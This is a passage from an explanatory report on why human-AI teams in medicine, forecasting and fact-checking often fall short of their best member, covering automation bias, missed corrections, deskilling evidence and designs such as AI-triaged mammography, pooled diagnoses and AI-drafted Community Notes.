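1. Handle a small pilot set of tasks all three ways, and use it to predict how a person or an agent alone would do on other tasks.
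2. Give each later task some probability of a repeat by a person alone, and another of a repeat by the agent alone. Tasks get a higher probability if the outcome is hard to predict, if a repeat is cheap, or if the comparison is close.
3. Use the predictions for tasks nobody repeats, and correct them with the results from those that someone does. If one task in five gets a repeat, each correction counts five times.
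4. Keep the hybrid only if it is better than both alternatives by more than chance would explain.

In simulations where the hybrid's lead over one party was much smaller than its lead over the other, this method correctly detected the hybrid's advantage over both in 77 percent of runs, compared with 65 percent for a standard method with the same budget. When the two leads were about equal, the new method did worse, at 39 percent against 44 percent. A company that uses a strong AI might well face the first situation, because the hybrid's advantage over the person is often obvious and its advantage over the AI is not. Most of the repeats would then go to the AI, which is usually cheaper to run again.

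## Why do combinations fall short of their best member?

A person who sees every answer a machine gives could match its score by copying them all. So when the machine is the stronger member but the hybrid scores lower than it does, either people are rejecting some of its good answers or the machine is getting a worse version of the problem than it got alone. Both happen. People also accept bad answers, and after months of working with a machine they may be less able to tell which answers are bad.

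### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, where 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays on the usual scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image was shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made the rating wrong for 12 of the 40 test images.

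| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups' results are nearly identical when the suggestions are right. Differences between the images may explain some of the drop, but they are unlikely to explain 60 points of it. The rest probably happens because readers who see a suggestion only decide whether it looks acceptable instead of working out a rating themselves, and a wrong rating can look acceptable.

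Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and let them consult advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. That group scored 73 percent, while the other group scored 85 percent. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically.

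### Rejecting right advice

When the AI is strong and the researchers haven't tampered with it, people can lose more accuracy by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, on difficult kidney cases. A case counted as solved if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. The 44 doctors who worked without AI solved 37.2 percent. The other 53 answered on their own first, then saw a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their answer. They solved 57.5 percent, while GPT-5 alone solved 77.1 percent.

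Most of the missing 20 points were lost when doctors failed to adopt GPT-5's correct answers. In 178 answers the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and stayed wrong on the other 93. Bad advice turned only 1 of 69 correct first answers into a wrong one. The 69 appear to be all of the group's correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right, so wrong advice probably misled the doctors who saw it somewhat more often than 1 time in 69, but that loss is still small next to the 93 missed corrections. By the same counts, doctors who kept all their own right answers and accepted every right suggestion would have solved about 90 percent of the cases and beaten GPT-5.

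Bentegeac and colleagues call this a failure of uptake and point to earlier research in which physicians filtered AI output through their own reasoning. That is sensible when the reasoning is good, but reasoning that has just led a physician to a wrong diagnosis will also tend to make the right one look implausible.

Over-reliance and under-reliance probably dominate under different conditions. The mammography readers saw a suggestion before they had formed an opinion, which favors over-reliance. The kidney doctors had already committed to an answer, which favors under-reliance. The clinicians in the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalyzed had also answered first, and where the AI was better than they were, they kept their own answer in most disagreements. Expertise seems to matter too, since the experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often.

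Whether over-reliance or under-reliance causes more errors depends on how often the machine is right when it and the person disagree. Suppose they disagree 100 times, and the machine is right in 80 of those cases and the person in the other 20. Someone who always accepts the machine's answer gets 80 right, while someone who keeps their own answer in a random half of the cases gets only 50. If the machine were right in just 40 of the 100, always accepting its answer would get 40 right and never accepting it would get 60. As machines improve, under-reliance therefore comes to cause more errors on average, though one wrong suggestion that a doctor accepts can still do more harm than many right ones that the doctor ignores.

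### Less practice at harder work

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the operators of automated plants such as factories and power stations. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to both jobs. Even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator needs them just when something unusual has gone wrong. The most reliable systems give operators the least practice, so they may need the most spending on training. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant have skills from running it manually that their successors will lack.

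In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. Recent software marks suspected growths on the live picture. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using such software at the end of 2021, but only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

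The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) before doctors had the software to 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterward, a drop of 6 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In the later period, the rate with the software on was 25.3 percent. A clinic that looked only at that period would have concluded that AI helped, even though its doctors had done at least as well before they had it.

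The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because the patients and the workload changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the heavier workload could explain the result. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, as one would expect if luck had raised those early figures. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

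Even if AI was the cause, doctors with an average of 27.6 years of experience are unlikely to lose a skill in three months. A loss of attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on, and another in which doctors found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. In the kidney trial, the doctors who were going to see GPT-5's suggestion got 25.4 percent right on their first try, compared with 37.2 percent for the group without AI. They may have put less work into an answer they could revise, although with about 50 people in each group some of the gap could be chance.

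van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter about the Polish study, prefer to speak of skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practice that part less and attend to others, and this becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the abilities needed when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

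Later studies have mostly not found a lasting loss. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used detection software. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

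| Doctors | Before | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, so rivalry between research groups is unlikely to explain the difference. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so performance might drop while doctors are using AI and recover after they stop. The Norwegian study has its own weaknesses. Several of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had up to two years of extra practice by then, which could hide a loss of skill.

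*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) fits this explanation less well. A Japanese hospital put the software in half of its examination rooms, and over three years of regular use, doctors' detection rate in the rooms without it did not decline. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill among endoscopists is therefore weak, and the drop in Poland may have been temporary or caused by the unusual winter there.

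Even if using software weakened people's unaided skills, the hybrid would not necessarily perform worse. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 facilities that got the software and fell slightly at 97 others. The study measured doctors' performance with the software available, so it can't show whether their unaided skill changed. An accompanying editorial raises the concern that the software could hide a trainee's weaknesses until they have to work without it. But in a small study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), those who had trained with AI later performed better without it than their conventionally trained colleagues.

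The evidence of a short-term effect is firmer outside medicine. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help raised participants' scores while they had it, but once it was removed, they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had never had it. Liu attributes this to people coming to expect immediate answers and losing the experience of working through difficulty. This evidence doesn't establish whether the effect lasts for weeks.

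### What gets lost in conversation

Copying the machine's answer only works if the machine has a full description of the problem. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when members of the public have to supply that description. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

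The models did very well when the researchers gave them the full scenario. In conversation with a participant they did less well, and participants then left out many of the right suggestions they received:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
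| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used one, and the two groups were about equal at deciding what to do next. So these hybrids didn't even show augmentation, which would have required them to outperform people working alone.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of them were right. Participants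 then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were right, so they were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

Even doctors, who know what information matters, gained little from GPT-4 in the trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, although the model did very well alone. All the doctors whose transcripts survived had used the model, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But when GPT-4 worked alone, it got the complete case and a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts, while the doctors wrote their own questions. Poor prompting may therefore explain the result, and doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

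Writing a case summary takes skill, and a model that scores 90 percent on a set of finished summaries hasn't been tested on that skill. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first words and such a summary the "preformulation gap". It proposes testing whether models ask the key questions first, correct a patient's unsafe plan and leave notes that a clinician can use.

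Better questions may not be enough, because models can also fail to use what people tell them. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested six models on growing portions of triage conversations, which are used to decide how urgently a patient needs care. The models' accuracy stopped improving as the conversations went on. They tended to settle on an urgency level earlier than expert clinicians did, based on the first complaint. The probability they gave to the correct level fell as more evidence came in. Two prompting and decoding methods meant to improve reasoning did not remove the problem. So a patient who remembers an important symptom in the fifth message may not get a better answer.

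Bean and colleagues used models from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment with members of the public and the much stronger models of 2026. The result is hard to predict, because a stronger model might ask better questions but would still depend on people to recognize a good answer.

A person conversing with a language model sometimes does better than either would alone. In the randomized trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either unaided students or the model alone.

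### More output than anyone can check

Suppose a person needs 50 minutes to draft a page and 10 minutes to check it. If software drafts the page in one minute, the whole job takes 11 minutes instead of 60. Making the software infinitely fast would save only one more minute, since checking still takes 10. In 100 minutes, the software could draft 100 pages, but the person could check only ten. The team then has to choose between leaving most of the output unused and using pages that nobody has read properly.

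In a small example, a research sprint that Sankaran and Banerjee ran at Microsoft, observers logged 33 interactions between three teams and their AI tools. The teams accepted one output as it was, modified five and rejected none. The log has no decision for the other 27. Two teams each said they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". One team decided to design its experiment without AI because there would not have been time to undo a mistake at that stage.

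Working separately made checking harder. Members held private conversations with their own AI assistants, so colleagues saw the results without the reasoning behind them. Anthropic's Claude drafted a summary of one team's hypotheses that was full of acronyms the other members didn't know. When the researchers asked what the teams would change, no team wanted a stronger model, and all wanted to do the stages one after another instead of in parallel.

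This was a small pilot with a tight deadline. A missing record doesn't prove that nobody evaluated an output, since people may have judged it privately or the observers may have been too busy to write it down. The pilot also had no group without AI, so the deadline alone could have caused the behavior. Sankaran and Banerjee present the bottleneck as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments, which seems about right.

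Checking can take extra time even when it helps. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. In the kidney trial, time did not differ between the groups.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

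*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, including asking for their own decision first and making them wait for the AI's. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. In the kidney trial, people also answered before seeing the advice, and there was very little over-reliance, but there were also the 93 missed corrections. Having people answer first is a good remedy if a hybrid's main problem is accepting wrong advice, but it may make things worse if the main problem is rejecting right advice.

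Whether the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first may matter less if the software also helps with disagreements between them. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis and then listed where it agreed and differed with the doctor's. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they saw it second, which was not a significant difference. Doctors using conventional resources scored 75 percent, and the AI alone scored 90 percent. This is a better result than in the earlier GPT-4 trial, but doctors working with the AI still did not outperform the AI alone.

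**Showing the reasoning.** Explanations had no detectable effect on average in the 2024 meta-analysis, but their form may matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed radiology cases with different kinds of advice. A plain answer improved accuracy by 5.0 points over no advice and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5 points, though both gains could be due to chance. Advice that explained the reasoning step by step improved it by 12.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning may make it easier to see why a suggestion is right, which is what the kidney doctors needed, but fluent reasoning could also make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive.

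In the study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that included the bird photographs, telling people how accurate the AI was on each type of case raised their accuracy on some tasks, because they overruled it more where it was weak and followed it more where it was strong. This requires knowing the AI's weak spots, which can change with every new version. General training courses on AI are easier to provide, but the evidence for them is less direct. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a second trial in Pakistan in which doctors who had taken an AI course scored 71.4 percent with a language model and 42.6 percent without. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial measures how much the model helped trained doctors, not how much the training helped. The planted errors still misled doctors who had taken a similar course.

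Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some wrong answers, and less personal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. Warnings can help only if they appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong. A model that is confidently wrong gives no warning, and a model that hedges on everything would encourage the under-reliance that already leads doctors to miss right answers.

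**Practice without the machine.** Bainbridge suggested that operators should control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that is impractical. van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar measures for endoscopy, with scheduled periods of routine work or simulation while the AI is off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The Polish clinics already had plenty of days without AI, and their doctors' detection rate on those days still fell. Switching the software off some of the time may therefore not be enough, and nobody seems to have tested whether deliberate practice works better.

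## Which ways of dividing the work have produced gains?

In most of the disappointing experiments, a machine gave advice and a person decided case by case whether to take it. In other designs, software sets how much human attention each case gets, a formula merges answers that people and programs gave separately, or a program writes drafts that people accept or reject. Each has produced a gain in at least one large, well-documented case, but the baselines differ a lot and some of the cases have no score for the AI alone.

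### Sorting cases by risk

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening program. In the MASAI trial, researchers tested whether software could decide which mammograms need both. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

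In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious findings on the images. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This design is more cautious than deferral because the software never cleared a woman without a radiologist also reading her examination.

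About 90 percent of the examinations went to one radiologist instead of two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, which explains nearly all of the labor saving. If nine women in ten need one reading and the tenth needs two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45 percent fewer. The reported cut in reading workload was 44 percent.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
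|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the rates between screenings from HealthDay (2026), and the last two rows from Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The third row follows from the first two, since 6.4 is about 80.5 percent of 6.4 + 1.55.

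Cancers that appear between screenings matter because they include the ones that radiologists missed. The AI group had 12 percent fewer of them, but that is a difference of about 11 women (roughly 82 against 93), which could easily be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse than double reading by more than a preset margin, and it did.

Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer turned up before the next screening, which makes the gain in the share of cancers found a little harder to interpret. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have come to light later, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the optimistic view, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from the women's next round of screening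 would help settle this.

False alarms did not increase, affecting 1.5 percent of each group in the interim report on the first 80,033 women, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. This is reassuring given how badly planted errors misled radiologists in the laboratory study, though wrong suggestions were far more common there than they are likely to be in ordinary screening.

MASAI used a demanding baseline of two radiologists but did not score the AI alone. A separate trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 percent fewer, which was within the non-inferiority margin. The evidence is therefore strong for augmentation but only suggestive for synergy. MASAI also changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so it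 can't show which change raised detection. The marks seem more likely, since fewer readers would not normally find more cancers.

### Pooling separate diagnoses

The Human Diagnosis Project collects diagnoses of short written cases, called vignettes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' answers from the project with answers from several language models. idw, a German science news service, reports a total of more than 40,000 diagnoses on over 2,100 vignettes.

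The researchers assembled groups on a computer from answers that each member had given alone, and no physician saw a model's answer. Some groups had only physicians, some only models, and some both. Each member supplied a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A program matched different names for the same disease, gave more weight to diagnoses near the top of a list, and added up the results.

A small invented example shows what this can do. Suppose first place on a list is worth 1 point and second place half a point:

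| Member | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Physician A | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism |
| Physician B | Heart failure | Pulmonary embolism |
| Language model | Pulmonary embolism | Pericarditis |

Pulmonary embolism gets 2 points and nothing else gets more than 1. It wins even though neither physician put it first.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than groups of only physicians and groups of only models. Adding a single model to a group of physicians helped, and so did adding a physician to a group of models. The study includes both baselines needed to show synergy, people alone and models alone. Both are fairly hard to beat, because a group usually outperforms its average member.

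Mixed groups did better because physicians and models tended to fail on different cases and in different ways. When the physicians in a group all missed the diagnosis, a model supplied it in 31 to 51 percent of cases, according to ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses*. Such differences help more on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no questions. Suppose three judges are each right half the time, independently of one another. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote is also right half the time, because two wrong judges always agree. If there are many possible answers and wrong judges never pick the same one, any two judges who agree are right. The vote is then right 62.5 percent of the time, even if three-way splits are decided at random. Real mistakes overlap more than this because some wrong diagnoses tempt everybody, but mixed groups did have their clearest advantage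 on complex, open-ended questions.

Pooling also avoids the missed corrections of the kidney trial, because a formula combines the answers and nobody has to give up a first impression. But nobody in a pooled group can veto an absurd answer or ask the patient another question. The vignettes were finished summaries, which someone has to produce first. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the physicians' contribution may well be different now.

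### Pooling forecasts

Forecasting suits this kind of design because every question eventually gets an answer. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether machine forecasts could improve on a crowd. A typical question was what gasoline would cost in Nairobi in November 2019.

Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, describe the system they entered, SAGE, and its results on 398 questions over eight months in 2019. They randomly assigned 547 paid online workers to see historical data, the data plus a statistical model's forecast, or an adjustable version of the model. IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people on another website with no charts or machine forecasts. SAGE then produced one forecast per question by a formula:

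1. Keep the most recent 40 percent of the human forecasts and give older ones less weight.
2. Give more weight to people with good records, people who updated often in small steps, and people who explained their reasoning at length.
3. Add the machine's forecast, counted as eight average people if the question had a suitable series of past data, and as four otherwise.
4. Adjust the result for overconfidence or underconfidence.

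The competition used a Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and what happened, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best control method. This is the 10 percent gain that IARPA lists among the program's accomplishments.

Most of that gain came from combining people's forecasts, not from adding machine forecasts to the formula. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that SAGE's way of averaging people would have produced 31 percent of the advantage when applied to the control group's forecasts, and 97 percent when applied to both groups together. SAGE's best method used both groups, so it drew on about twice as many people as the control. Some of the extra people had seen machine forecasts, which probably helped them, but a larger crowd would help anyway.

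The comparisons that isolate the machine's contribution show smaller effects. Combined forecasts from groups who could see the machine's forecasts were 6 percent better than those from groups who couldn't, and including the machine's forecasts in the combining formula improved the score by another 2 to 3 percent. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own. Among individuals, only the most skilled forecasters benefited from seeing the machine's forecasts.

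On 153 questions, the best statistical model alone beat the average person but did slightly worse than the best combination of human forecasts. Its accuracy across questions was only weakly correlated with the crowd's (0.3), so combining the two could improve accuracy. The hybrid's advantage was clearer when human forecasts were scarce. When Benjamin and colleagues deleted forecasts at random to imitate a crowd spread over many more questions, accuracy fell less if the machine was included.

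Language models, unlike the statistical models of 2019, can read the news. In 2024, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people a language model as an assistant and found that their forecasts were 24 to 28 percent more accurate than those of people with a weaker model that offered no predictions. They did not compare these forecasts with the assistant's own. In another 2024 study, Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median forecast of twelve language models was about as good as that of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions. Two of the models became more accurate when shown the crowd's forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better.

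In October 2025, the organizers of ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting ability, reported that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) still outperformed the best language model. They projected that models would catch up around November 2026, give or take a year or more. Alur, Stadie and colleagues reported in late 2025 that their AI forecaster, which searches the news and reconciles several forecasts of its own, had already matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, it was less accurate than the market price, but combining its forecasts with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone.

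It is therefore reasonable to think that, as of late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best individuals, and possibly better. The market result is the best evidence that human input can still improve them, although some of the traders are programs and the AI in that result is now a year out of date. Byun and Wilder found that people's and models' forecasting errors are positively correlated, which also limits how much combining their forecasts can help.

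*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses data from the IARPA competition and ForecastBench to examine a way of pooling yes-or-no answers that takes less of people's time. A person and a machine answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie only if they disagree. In the earlier example, where the person is right 80 percent of the time and the machine 85 percent with independent errors, the two disagree on 290 of 1,000 questions. An equally good second person, also independent, would settle 232 of those correctly, bringing the total correct to 912. A majority vote of three such people would get 896 right and require more than twice as many human answers. The advantage shrinks when errors are shared, because the second person will often make the same mistakes as the first.

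### Machine drafts and human judgment

Community Notes is a system on X, formerly Twitter, in which volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if its ratings pass a test. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, as long as human raters alone decided which ones appear. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

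The test isn't a majority vote. A program looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with one another. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and fits this equation to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program estimates each person's viewpoint from their past ratings, and in practice it roughly follows the political left and right. If one side likes a note and the other dislikes it, the viewpoint term explains the pattern and the note's helpfulness stays low. But viewpoint can't explain why both sides like a note, so in that case its helpfulness goes up. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X requires a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a note viewpoint within 0.5 of neutral, along with some further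 checks.

The program also pulls the helpfulness of notes with few ratings toward zero. Laprevotte shows that the effect is like starting every note with about nine ratings that count for nothing:

note's helpfulness = average unexplained rating × k / (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and the unexplained rating is what remains after subtracting the other terms. A note whose unexplained ratings average 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, while one that averages 0.5 needs 36. This makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but it also leaves many good notes without enough ratings to qualify. Laprevotte found that a third of the approximately 530,000 notes that had passed every other main check would qualify if they received more ratings like the ones they already had.

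Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for X's owner, explain in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that an AI writer's daily limit depends on how its earlier notes fared under this rule. A net success rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows the maximum of 500.

The number of Community Notes that X shows each day grew by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, but human output did not fall sharply over the period. In the first seven months, people wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. X showed 18.0 percent of the AI-written notes from those months and 8.9 percent of the human-written ones.

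That comparison favors the AI writers, because they work from lists of posts that users have already flagged and can skip unpromising ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. The human rate is about double the usual one, which suggests that the choice of posts accounts for much of the AI's apparent advantage. But their AI writer also had a disadvantage, because it could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. Its notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Among people who rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. The AI probably writes somewhat better notes on average, and much of the difference in how many X shows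 comes from timing and selection.

Human raters' complaints show most clearly what they add, which is a judgment about whether a note is needed. In Li and Bakker's data, raters marked AI notes as "not needed" in 37 percent of unfavorable or mixed ratings, compared with 26 percent for human notes. R Street Institute describes an AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, and so would have passed an accuracy check, but the post was only a joke.

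None of these studies tested publishing AI notes without ratings, so there is no AI-alone result. It would be hard to get one from the same data, since the ratings are both the human part of the system and the measure of its quality. A high score also means that people with different views found a note helpful, not necessarily that it is true.

A closer collaboration on the same platform did worse. In February 2026, X introduced notes that an AI drafts and then rewrites in response to people's suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the suggestions improved the notes, but only 1.8 percent of these notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of notes by AI alone and 9.0 percent by people alone. Each new version has to collect ratings again, and only 41 percent of the people who rated the first version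 rated the second. The posts may also have been harder, since three-quarters of them had no other note. The low rate doesn't prove that writing together is a bad idea, but it shows how a design can need more attention than people give it, even when each contribution helps.

Critics object mainly to who writes the notes. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, calculated that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues report that X's own AI writer produced 52 percent in June. Keith Coleman, an X executive, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes shows that people value them. Raters can reject notes, but they can only approve what someone has submitted. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had no human note, so a few operators now have a lot of influence over which posts get corrected.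 Laprevotte also cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes.

Even honest raters take time, and notes appear on average about 26 hours after the post, when most people who will see it already have. Laprevotte proposes showing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence behind several notes that X has already shown. In a replay of X's data, this added about 36,000 notes but showed the others a median of only 0.9 hours earlier.

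### What the successes have in common

| Division of work | Human baseline | AI-alone result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sets the number of radiologists | Two radiologists | Not in MASAI; in ScreenTrustCAD, about equal to two radiologists | More cancers found with 44% less reading |
| A formula merges separate diagnoses | Groups of physicians | Yes, single models and groups of models | Mixed groups beat both |
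| A formula merges forecasts | A separate crowd without machine forecasts | Yes, on 153 of 398 questions | About 10%, mostly from people and how the formula averaged them |
| AI writes notes and people rate them | Notes that people wrote | None without human ratings | 86% more notes shown per day |

Saving human attention for the cases that need it has the strongest experimental support, because MASAI was a large randomized trial and the workload fell without any loss of accuracy. Similarly, in simulations with their forecasting data, Benjamin and colleagues found that dropping the weakest forecasters and limiting the number of forecasts on popular questions gave slightly better accuracy with 38 percent of the forecasts. Combining people and software that make different errors also has direct support, since Zöller and colleagues compared mixed and unmixed groups on the same vignettes. But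 they did this by recombining recorded answers, and no one has shown in a trial that patients do better.

In all four successes, a rule fixed in advance determines how much the machine's output counts, so no individual has to decide on the spot whether to trust it. This may explain why they did better than systems in which the AI only advises, but the evidence comes only from comparing cases. Nobody randomly assigned the same people and the same AI to the two arrangements. The closest test, the forecasting competition, doesn't favor the rule. Showing people the machine's forecast helped at least as much as adding it by formula, and neither effect was significant.

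Giving people and software different parts of the task may also help. Hybrids that did this outperformed others in the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, but that comparison is also between experiments with different tasks. In the three strongest cases, people could later check the outcome, such as a biopsy result, a known diagnosis or whether an event happened, so designers can find out whether they gave the machine the right weight. Community Notes relies only on raters' opinions, so it is harder to tell whether its division of work is producing better-informed readers or just more notes.

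## Does the human still add anything once the machine is stronger?

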